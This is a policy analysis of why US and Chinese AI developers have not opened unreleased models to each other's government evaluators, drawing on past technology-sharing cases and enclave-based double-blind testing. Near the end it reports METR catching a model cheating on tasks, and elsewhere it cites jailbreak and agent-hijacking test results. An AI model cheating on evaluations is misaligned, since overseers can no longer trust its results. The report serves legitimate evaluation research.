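In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a programme of exchanges with their Chinese counterparts. They worked on ways to verify arms control agreements and to guard and count nuclear material, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated some of the equipment for this work at an institute in Beijing. The laboratories belonged to governments, not companies, and were not competing for a market. They exchanged techniques for protecting nuclear material rather than weapon designs. Each side gained some confidence that the other was protecting its bomb material, and either could stop at any time.

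The programme collapsed after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox published a report in 1999 accusing China of stealing design information on American warheads. China denied it. The alleged thefts went back to the 1970s, long before the exchanges began, and nobody had shared the secrets in the exchanges. But once Congress saw the laboratories as a target for Chinese spies, visits by Chinese scientists were politically impossible to defend.

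In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend bringing more scientists and technical experts into unofficial and semi-official dialogues on AI. They suggest that American national laboratories, including a centre at Sandia that works on cooperative monitoring, help arrange them. Camp and Bachman work for Sandia, so they have an interest in the proposal. Dialogues about methods would be closer to what the laboratories did in the 1990s than to testing a model.

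### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

By 2010 British operators used a lot of Huawei's equipment in their telephone and internet networks, and the British government worried that flaws or back doors could let China spy on those networks or shut them down. Huawei agreed to open an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists would search its products for weaknesses. The United States was not involved in running the centre, so it is an example of dealings between a Chinese company and a Western government, not between Washington and Beijing.

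The evaluators were Huawei employees. A parliamentary committee objected to this in 2013 and recommended that they work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, instead. The UK government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concluded that they should stay on Huawei's payroll. As employees, they could see the company's code and talk to its designers. Outsiders would have faced the nondisclosure agreements that Huawei had signed with hundreds of its suppliers, which Huawei couldn't waive on its own.

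Britain got other kinds of control in exchange. Evaluators needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ could already veto appointments through the vetting process, and after the review it also led the selection of senior staff. From 2014 a senior GCHQ official chaired a quarterly oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. They looked at who controlled its budget, hiring and reports, and whether Huawei delivered equipment on time.

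When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams approved the new premises, and Huawei's headquarters separately accredited them to hold all of the company's source code. That year 38 people completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of whole network set-ups, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

The oversight board reported serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and found that the company had made no material progress on problems from the year before. It could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The board published this with the agreement of every member, including the Huawei executive, and without a confidential annex. Huawei's seat on the board evidently didn't let it soften the conclusions much.

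The evaluators also had to establish that the code they read was the code that ran in British networks, a match engineers call binary equivalence. Outside evaluators of AI models face the same problem, because a developer could change the model after the test. It took until 2020, ten years after the centre opened, for the oversight board to report eight product builds that met the standard that year, and Huawei promised to extend it to all official releases for British operators.

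In 2019 the British evaluators examining Huawei's code found a flaw so severe that they did not tell the company about it, according to TechRound. The British authorities did not think the Chinese state had planted the defects they found, and saw no sign that anyone had exploited this one. Huawei had opened its code partly to get its mistakes fixed, but the evaluators put Britain's security first. That may have been sensible while British networks were still exposed, but it shows how a government evaluator's duties can conflict.

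No leak of Huawei's code from the centre is publicly known. American sanctions, rather than a leak, did much of the damage to the arrangement. The United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted its access to American technology and reduced the centre's output. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 because this was the only way to keep it going, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The United States had tightened the sanctions in May 2020, and British cyber security officials feared they could no longer vouch for some future Huawei products. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks.

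In 2022, the UK government turned that decision into a legal order to 35 network operators, with a deadline at the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). It has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with what it calls stronger departmental governance, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### What market access could and couldn't enforce

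The table compares the five cases.

| Case | What one side showed, and where | Promise | What each side wanted | What kept people to it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit inspections, 2022 | Chinese auditors' working papers, to American inspectors in Hong Kong | Protocol between the PCAOB and two Chinese authorities | US: reliable accounts. China: continued US listings | Threat of a trading ban | Ban threat lifted in December 2022; more inspections planned |
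| Windows source code, from 2003 | Source code, to CNITSEC and partners, online and in a Beijing laboratory | Licence restrictions | Microsoft: sales. China: assurance about Windows | Microsoft could withdraw access | Allegation of misuse in 2009; Microsoft expanded access in 2016 |
| Early warnings, from 2008 | Details of unpatched flaws, to about a dozen Chinese companies by 2025 | Nondisclosure agreement and a ban on attacks | Microsoft: protected customers. Members: better products | Suspension or expulsion | Suspected leak; Microsoft restricted Chinese members in July 2025 |
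| Nuclear laboratories, 1990s | Techniques for verification and for guarding nuclear material, in both countries | Agreed programme of exchanges | Confidence in the other side's safeguards | Either side could stop | Collapsed after spying allegations in 1999 |
| Huawei's British centre, from 2010 | Source code and equipment, to cleared Huawei employees in Banbury | Arrangements with the British government | Britain: safer networks. Huawei: sales | Access to the British market | US sanctions and a British ban on Huawei in 5G |

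Microsoft and Huawei opened their code because they wanted to sell in the other country, and Beijing opened its auditors' files partly because it risked losing American investors. No court had managed to open those files, and the SEC's case against the accounting firms had ended in modest payments. The threat of a trading ban led to access to complete working papers within two years.

But a court that enforces an NDA punishes the person who misuses a secret after seeing it. Market access did very little to punish misuse. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a foreign country, and the government there demands to examine its model as a condition of staying. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a leak that would cost it $1 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, so it agrees. Nothing in that calculation gives the government's evaluators a reason to keep the secret. If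 they leak it, the developer can threaten to leave the country, but leaving would cost it another $200 million a year.

Market access therefore favours whoever controls the market. If an American inspector had passed on a Chinese company's secrets in 2022, China could have stopped the inspections, but that would have restarted the countdown to a trading ban. Microsoft was in a similar position in China after the 2009 cable. It could have withdrawn the source code, but that would have annoyed a government whose goodwill it needed to sell Windows.

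Microsoft had more power in its early-warning programme because the Chinese companies wanted something it controlled. It punished them by ending their access, much as a developer can stop inviting an evaluator. But it acted after the hackers had done their damage, and it punished all the Chinese companies because it couldn't publicly identify a culprit.

If the United States and China opened their AI companies to each other's authorities, each government's leverage would depend on how much the other country's companies wanted to sell in its market. A company with no sales there has nothing to lose by refusing. In 2022 Beijing gave up an objection it had held for more than a decade because Chinese companies strongly wanted American investors. It is hard to think of anything an American AI developer wants as much from China today.

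### When a home government overrides a company's promise

Chinese accounting firms that wanted to do business in America had to answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but for years their own government barred them from handing over the files it requested. After the Chinese government changed its position and regulators from the two countries signed a protocol, the same firms produced unredacted files within weeks, which suggests that the regulators' agreement had mattered much more than the firms' willingness to cooperate.

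Governments can also demand that a company disclose what it promised to keep secret. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Huawei has argued that Chinese law doesn't oblige it to install back doors, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches, particularly abroad. But a Chinese company that received a request under this law would have little chance of resisting it in a Chinese court. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require communications providers to help it monitor foreigners outside the country, usually in secret.

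A better-drafted NDA wouldn't solve this. Most NDAs, like OpenAI's published terms, permit disclosures that the law requires, so a company that obeyed its government might not be in breach. An intelligence service would probably forbid the company to disclose the request. Microsoft recognised the problem in 2025 when it changed its policy to sort members by what their governments require of them, rather than by whether they signed the contract or how they have behaved.

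Governments can also cut off arrangements that a company wants to continue. Microsoft removed the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 from its early-warning programme after the United States put it on the Entity List. The same sanctions hampered Huawei's centre in Banbury, even though Britain and Huawei both wanted it to keep working. An exchange between a developer and a foreign evaluator would therefore need both governments to consent at the start and to keep allowing it afterwards. It might also need the same from a third government if either side uses that country's technology.

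Two governments that distrust each other can accept a promise more easily if each can check whether the other is keeping it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify about AI and where the limits are. The twelve authors come from China, the United States and elsewhere. They examine how broad goals for governing AI could become concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

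China's promise of access under the audit protocol could be checked. The PCAOB broke "complete access" into three conditions before it sent anyone to Hong Kong, and after nine weeks of work it knew whether China had met them. CNITSEC's promise to respect Microsoft's licence was harder to check, because Microsoft had no way to observe what the people who read its source code did with what they learned. Testing an AI model would involve both kinds of promise. An evaluator could soon check whether it had received the access it was due, but a developer could hardly check how the results were used.

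Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. Some of the mechanisms they discuss are more mature than others, and they call for government authorities and companies to take part in further research and testing. They also want the two countries to consider how to develop verification tools that both trust. That trust would matter a great deal to a developer that had to let a rival government's equipment near its models.

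## Why has no US or Chinese developer offered early access to the other side's government evaluators?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an American developer offering a Chinese government evaluator access to a model before release, or a Chinese developer offering it to CAISI, the American government evaluator. The closest recorded case is a Chinese request that Anthropic refused.

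### The request in Singapore

In the spring of 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, a model the company had shown only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. They were at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial meeting of the kind that often paves the way for formal talks. Anthropic refused. The exchange alarmed officials at the White House's National Security Council, and American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

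This was not quite a request for pre-deployment testing, since the person who asked worked for a think tank and may have wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese (or American) software rather than to evaluate the model's safety. Anonymous American officials said Beijing approved the request, but they may have been guessing. If the Chinese government did want to ask, an unofficial meeting was a sensible place to do it, because Beijing could deny involvement if the answer was no.

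The public learned of this request only because someone told a newspaper. A developer that made a private offer to the other side would have good reasons to keep quiet, and so would the government that received it. A single conversation could easily stay secret, but a regular testing programme would be harder to hide because it would involve company staff and officials in two governments.

The arrangements governments have announced leave out the other side. China attended the first day of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on AI risks, but it was not among the governments that agreed with leading developers the next day to work together on testing models before release. In November 2024 the United States and its partners launched a network of AI safety institutes without China. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu,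 voluntarily committed to give trusted actors, such as each company's home government, information too sensitive to publish.

### Testing a model after its release

A government evaluator can test a model without an invitation if the model's weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

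Later that year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models. Such comparisons are now common enough that *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article about CAISI's agreements with American developers, includes a chart of both countries' model performance over time.

Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis of models from both countries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the leading American models are closed, so outsiders can send prompts and read answers but can't inspect the weights or remove the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in mainland China, which makes even this testing awkward for a Chinese government body.

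CAISI can therefore examine a published Chinese model more deeply than most outside evaluators have examined an unreleased American one. It can run white-box tests for as long as it likes, fine-tune the model and publish its findings, without an NDA or anyone's approval.

Open weights make early access less necessary for learning about a model, since evaluators can test it after release, but more important for preventing harm, since a warning may then come too late. If a test of a closed model goes badly the day after launch, the developer can switch the model off. If CAISI finds on the second day that a model with public weights can help design a pathogen, thousands of people may already have a copy.

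### American rules on access to a model

American export law has long restricted the transfer of sensitive technology, but until 2026 it didn't clearly apply to a foreigner typing prompts into a model on an American server. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. These opinions are still on the department's website, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A rule from January 2025 extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it.

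On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that went much further, requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had learned of ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

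On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a security review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown says that treating a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to one as an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that the department did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter struck down. According to Just Security, the department has often used such private letters to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment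 to China. Tech Policy Press described export controls as a blunt tool for restricting a model.

If an American developer wanted to let a Chinese government evaluator send prompts to an unreleased model for 20 days, it might not need a licence under the older opinions. Its lawyers would almost certainly tell it to ask anyway, because the June letter came without public warning and covered much less suspicious users than a Chinese government body. A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Deeper access would be even riskier, because documents about training or safeguards look more like the technology that export rules have always covered.

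The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules in a related area, restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power in November 2026 (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Renting chips to train a model is different from asking someone else's model questions, but the department is clearly more willing to regulate what foreigners do over the internet than it was ten years ago.

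Export law can't explain the whole history, however. From late 2023 to mid-2026, the Commerce Department's published view was that ordinary remote access needed no licence. During that time, American developers repeatedly gave the British institute early access to their models, but they are not known to have offered it to China.

### The White House's part in deciding who gets access

Since June 2026, the White House has influenced access mostly through requests. That month it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and described the limit as a short-term step.

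In July the Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. A person familiar with the programme told CNBC that it would have the White House approve which companies could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies decide their timing and scope. Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

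The official's account is legally correct, since the executive order on testing gave the government no power to block a launch. But a developer that had just seen Anthropic switch off two models would probably feel pressure to comply with a White House request.

### The British case

Britain is a good test of these explanations because it meets almost all the conditions for access that China lacks. It shares intelligence with the United States under long-standing agreements, has courts that American companies trust and is a large market for their products. Its AI Security Institute had spent nearly three years testing American models without a publicly known leak.

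In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them.

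Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from all but a set of American organisations while it coordinated with the government on expanding access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the models affected later that month included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Once those models were on sale, the institute could presumably have tested them as an ordinary customer, but it had lost the chance to report problems before launch.

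On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times took this as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. The developers and Trump's representatives had not yet responded to questions about the report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and expected the British government to push next for tougher security and international regulation.

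The institute's agreements with developers were voluntary, so holding a model back probably broke no promise a court would enforce. A binding contract would not have helped much. If Washington had issued an order like the June letter, the developer could have argued that the law prevented it from performing the contract. The developer would not have that defence if Washington had only made a request, so in principle Britain could have sued. But it is hard to imagine the British government risking the rest of its relationship with Washington by suing Anthropic for doing what the White House had asked.

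Developers also have an incentive not to offer this access. A developer's future dealings with its own government, which can shut down its product worldwide, are worth far more to it than future dealings with a foreign testing body, so if it has to disappoint one of them, it will disappoint the testing body.

The White House's objection was enough to stop American developers from sharing models with Britain, even though none of the other obstacles existed. After it reportedly withdrew the objection, developers could resume sharing because the trust, staff and working relationships were still in place. If the White House withdrew its objection to sharing with China, an American developer would still face all the other obstacles.

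The British case is one episode, and the reversal is known mainly from a single newspaper's report. The reversal also put partners' testing after the Americans' rather than refusing it permanently. China is not on any list of partners, and the alarm at the National Security Council over the Singapore request suggests that the White House would have objected if Anthropic had wanted to agree.

### Chinese rules on data, secrets and technology

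A Chinese developer that wanted to show CAISI an unreleased model would also have to consider its own government's export controls. Since 2020 China has required a licence to export some kinds of AI listed in its catalogue of restricted technologies, such as interactive interfaces and personalised recommendation. This requirement gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, the video app. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that was founded in China but had moved to Singapore, complied with the rules on exporting technology.

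China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. CAISI is a standards and testing body, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might want approval before sharing data with it. Other Chinese rules require a security review before anyone exports "important data", which the authorities can define broadly.

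Individuals also face legal risks. In 2023 China extended its Counter-Espionage Law to cover documents and data relating to national security and interests, without defining those interests precisely, and in 2024 it revised its state secrets law. An engineer could not be sure that it was legal to explain to American officials how an unreleased model finds software flaws, even if the company's managers had agreed. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information.

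The best evidence against this explanation is that Beijing lets developers publish their weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released strong models that anyone, including CAISI, can download. If Chinese law permits that, it seems unlikely to forbid three weeks of remote testing before release on technology-export grounds. Talking privately to a foreign government may be more sensitive than publishing weights, but the barrier would then be political discretion more than any particular rule.

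Chinese developers are also used to government testing before launch. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of this testing concerns forbidden political content rather than cyberattacks or pathogens. Still, a Chinese company that already opens its product to officials at home has no obvious reason to object to early testing itself.

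Nobody has publicly reported Beijing blocking an offer of early access to an American evaluator, and it may never have had to. The US government, by contrast, has sent American developers a written order and several requests about who may use their models.

### The missing remedy for a leak

An American developer whose secrets leaked through a Chinese government evaluator would have almost no way to recover its losses, largely because of sovereign immunity and the difficulty of collecting a judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers. If the accusations are right, a model's answers alone are valuable to competitors, and an evaluator with early access would get them before any customer did.

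Developers gave the British institute early access even though it is also part of a government, and an American developer whose secrets leaked from it would face some of the same problems with immunity. They relied on a shared interest in security and expected the British government to investigate and punish a leak. The lack of a remedy in court stops developers from giving access only when they also expect the other government to encourage or ignore a leak.

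This worry should be smaller for many Chinese developers, because they will soon publish their models' weights anyway. Suppose a developer loses $1 million for each day that a competitor has a copy of its model. If a Chinese developer plans to publish the weights in 20 days, a leak today would cost it at most $20 million. An American developer that plans to keep the same model closed for a year could lose $365 million. The Chinese developer might still want to protect its training methods, which published weights don't fully reveal, but an evaluator that only sends prompts would not learn much about them.

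This explanation is therefore strong for American developers and for Chinese developers with closed models, such as Alibaba, which kept the weights of its flagship Qwen3-Max private in 2025. It is weak for a Chinese developer that always publishes its weights.

### What early knowledge of hacking skills is worth

A government that tests a rival's model before release could learn how to attack before the victims can defend themselves. A Chinese agency that learned of software flaws while testing an American model could report them to the software's maker or pass them to an intelligence service. The American government has the same temptation, and it has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own use.

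The White House worried about this danger even with Britain. It wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If officials feared a few weeks in which an ally had a model and American networks were unprepared, they would fear the same situation much more with China.

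Early knowledge of a model can also help competitors who never use the model. DeepSeek had always relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Yang, Liu and Osawa reported that it then raised $7.4 billion from investors, and that people familiar with Liang's thinking traced the change to Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April. He needed to know only that such a model existed and roughly what it could do. Anthropic had announced this publicly, but a Chinese evaluator with early access could have told Beijing weeks sooner.

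*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately worried that someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. An honest test by Chinese evaluators would have confirmed their fears, because Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software. China would have benefited from the chance to run Mythos on its own software and fix the flaws it found, which Anthropic offered to selected partners. But it is difficult to give someone that ability without also letting them attack other people's software.

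This explanation is incomplete, because not every test is about hacking. A developer could let the other side's evaluators check whether a model deceives its users or tries to avoid being switched off, without letting them test its cyber skills. Nobody is known to have offered that either. The White House's caution is also selective. It told companies it planned to review closed models but not open ones, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 largely caught up with Anthropic's Fable and GPT-5.6 in July 2026. As the gap between the two countries' models closes, early access to the other side's models becomes less of an advantage.

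### Too little to gain

Opening a model to outsiders takes staff time and carries risk, so a developer needs a reason to do it. In Britain or the United States, it can help a developer win customers and government contracts and earn a good reputation with regulators. Microsoft once showed China its source code to gain access to the Chinese market, but market access gives American AI developers little reason to cooperate today. OpenAI cut off users in mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate.

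Chinese developers have somewhat more to gain. American companies can download their models for free, and many do, so a good report from CAISI could win over banks and hospitals that worry about security. But a Chinese developer might reasonably doubt that it would get a good report. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The results may well have been accurate, but few companies would volunteer an unreleased product to an agency whose boss uses its findings to promote their competitors.

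There is also a non-commercial reason to cooperate, since both countries would suffer if a model helped terrorists or escaped human control. This hasn't been enough by itself, because one company would bear the burden of providing access while everyone would share the safety benefit.

### Who would test, and who would ask?

For several years China had no obvious counterpart to CAISI or the British institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as that counterpart. The network includes universities and state-backed laboratories and has no known agreements to test unreleased American models. An American developer would also have to ask which other parts of the Chinese government would see the results.

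A Chinese developer would have the same question about CAISI and would know little about the rules. In the autumn of 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about the American testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had earlier made an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that sued for the documents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had already called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua published an explainer on why the White House had called AI companies to a closed meeting about the framework on 4 August.

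The lack of a counterpart might explain the absence of offers before 2025, but it explains less now. It also doesn't fit the Singapore request well, because Anthropic is not reported to have replied that it would consider a request from a proper testing body. CAISI isn't publicly known to have asked any Chinese developer for early access. It may see little point in asking when it can download most Chinese models a few weeks later.

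### Political cost

An American company that helped the Chinese government examine its best model would face hostile questions from both parties. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026, while Trump was hosting Xi, Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer and two colleagues held a news conference to pressure Trump over his dealings with Xi, in a debate that centred on AI export controls. Republicans have also attacked companies over China for years. A developer could lose government contracts or face a congressional hearing, even if its lawyers had approved every part of the evaluation.

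A Chinese developer's government might see cooperation with Washington as disloyal, particularly after American sanctions. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so Zhipu would have to explain at home why it was helping the department that sanctioned it. There are fewer public signs of such pressure in China, because legislators there don't publicly criticize the leadership, but the advice on travel is one.

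The risk of political backlash is hard to separate from the other explanations, since politicians object to access largely because they fear leaks and attacks. It can also change quickly. If Trump and Xi announced a joint test, a developer that took part could present itself as helping both presidents.

### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | American developers | Chinese developers | Enough alone? |
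|---|---|---|---|
| Home government's rules or objections | Strong since June 2026, weaker before | Plausible, but no known case of a blocked offer | Yes, as the British case suggests |
| No remedy for a leak | Strong | Weak if the weights will soon be public, strong if not | No: Britain got access without a reliable remedy either |
| Intelligence value of hacking skills | Strong | Moderate, and falling once weights are public | Only for tests that touch those skills |
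| Too little to gain | Strong | Moderate: they have American users but expect bad reports | Probably, for an unprompted offer |
| Open weights make early access less necessary | Hardly applies, since the leading models are closed | Strong | No: it removes one reason to ask but doesn't prevent an offer |
| No counterpart or request | Weaker since 2025, and Anthropic refused a request | Fairly strong, since CAISI isn't known to have asked | No |
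| Political cost | Strong | Probably strong, but less visible | Possibly |

The home government's objection is the most important reason an American developer would not make an offer today, because it would prevent one even if everything else changed. It doesn't explain why developers made no offer in 2024 or 2025. They had little to gain in China then and no way to punish a leak, which was probably enough to deter them. An American developer would now have to overcome those obstacles and also get the White House's consent.

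For Chinese developers, the reasons depend more on whether the company publishes its model's weights. A company with a closed flagship model is in much the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic, but with a different government to satisfy. A company that publishes its weights has much less to protect. It has probably held back more because no one has asked, it expects unfriendly treatment and it is unsure what Beijing would allow.

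This makes a first offer somewhat more likely from a Chinese developer than from an American one. Moonshot or DeepSeek could give CAISI remote access to a model a few weeks before publishing its weights, and would lose little if CAISI leaked. CAISI could then warn of a serious danger before the weights were released. The developer would need Beijing's permission, and it would want CAISI to promise that nobody in Washington would use the results to promote American AI, a promise CAISI might find hard to keep.

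## Could secure hardware, neutral evaluators or deposits replace the missing supports?

A developer that can't punish a foreign evaluator for a leak can still limit what the evaluator can take away. In the summer of 2026, Google let the auditing nonprofit AVERI test one of its models without seeing the weights, while AVERI kept its questions hidden from Google. Engineers call this a double-blind evaluation.

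### How the Gemini test worked

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as explosives, cyberattacks and self-harm.

The test ran in a secure enclave on Google's cloud. A manufacturer such as Intel burns secret numbers into each chip that supports enclaves. The chip uses these numbers to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data.

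Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the questions to Google. The chip therefore computes and signs a fingerprint of that software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. An outsider can check the signed fingerprint over the internet, a process called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also proposes it as a basis for AI safety tests.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

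1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with that of the software it expects.
3. Each party uploads its code and its secret files through an encrypted connection. The developer's files are the weights, and the evaluator's are the questions.
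4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive passages, but the hidden code can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose in advance.

AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

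Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of the same model, with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers in either test. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated both tests. It had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, but with an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, so nobody had secrets to protect.

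The AVERI test needed only one H100, an NVIDIA AI chip. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements rather than on this test. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a delay of just under 1% for a large open model with long inputs. Legal agreements and code review were a much bigger burden than the hardware. The leading models are also too big for one chip, so testing them this way would take a cluster of protected machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

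### What AVERI took on trust

AVERI couldn't inspect all of the Google code that handled its questions, because Gemini relied on some of Google's own functions and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. The code it couldn't inspect also wasn't limited to the approved list, and AVERI knew and accepted all of this.

Google also helped vouch for itself, since it owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it and comparing fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys. *Double Blind Evals* discloses all of this, including that half of its 30 authors work for Google.

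AVERI was therefore still relying partly on legal agreements and on Google's reputation. That was reasonable, since Google had little to gain from stealing the questions and much to lose if anyone found out. Google also risked little, because it had been selling the model for about a year.

### Which supports an enclave replaces

An enclave can replace part of an NDA. It keeps the evaluator from obtaining the weights, which protects them better than the threat of a penalty for selling them. In the formula for when an evaluator keeps its promise, the potential gain falls, so the penalty matters less. The enclave also makes the developer's promise not to train on the questions easier to believe. In principle, the evaluator's code could examine activations inside the enclave, which would allow some white-box testing without handing over the model.

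But the evaluator still learns whatever the test reveals. AVERI's staff read Gemini's answers, and no chip could have stopped them from describing them to a journalist. The parties could write the code to release only a score from the enclave, which would also give the developer little to redact in a prepublication review. The evaluator would then miss anything the score doesn't show. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by looking at what the model did, and a score alone might have counted the cheating as success.

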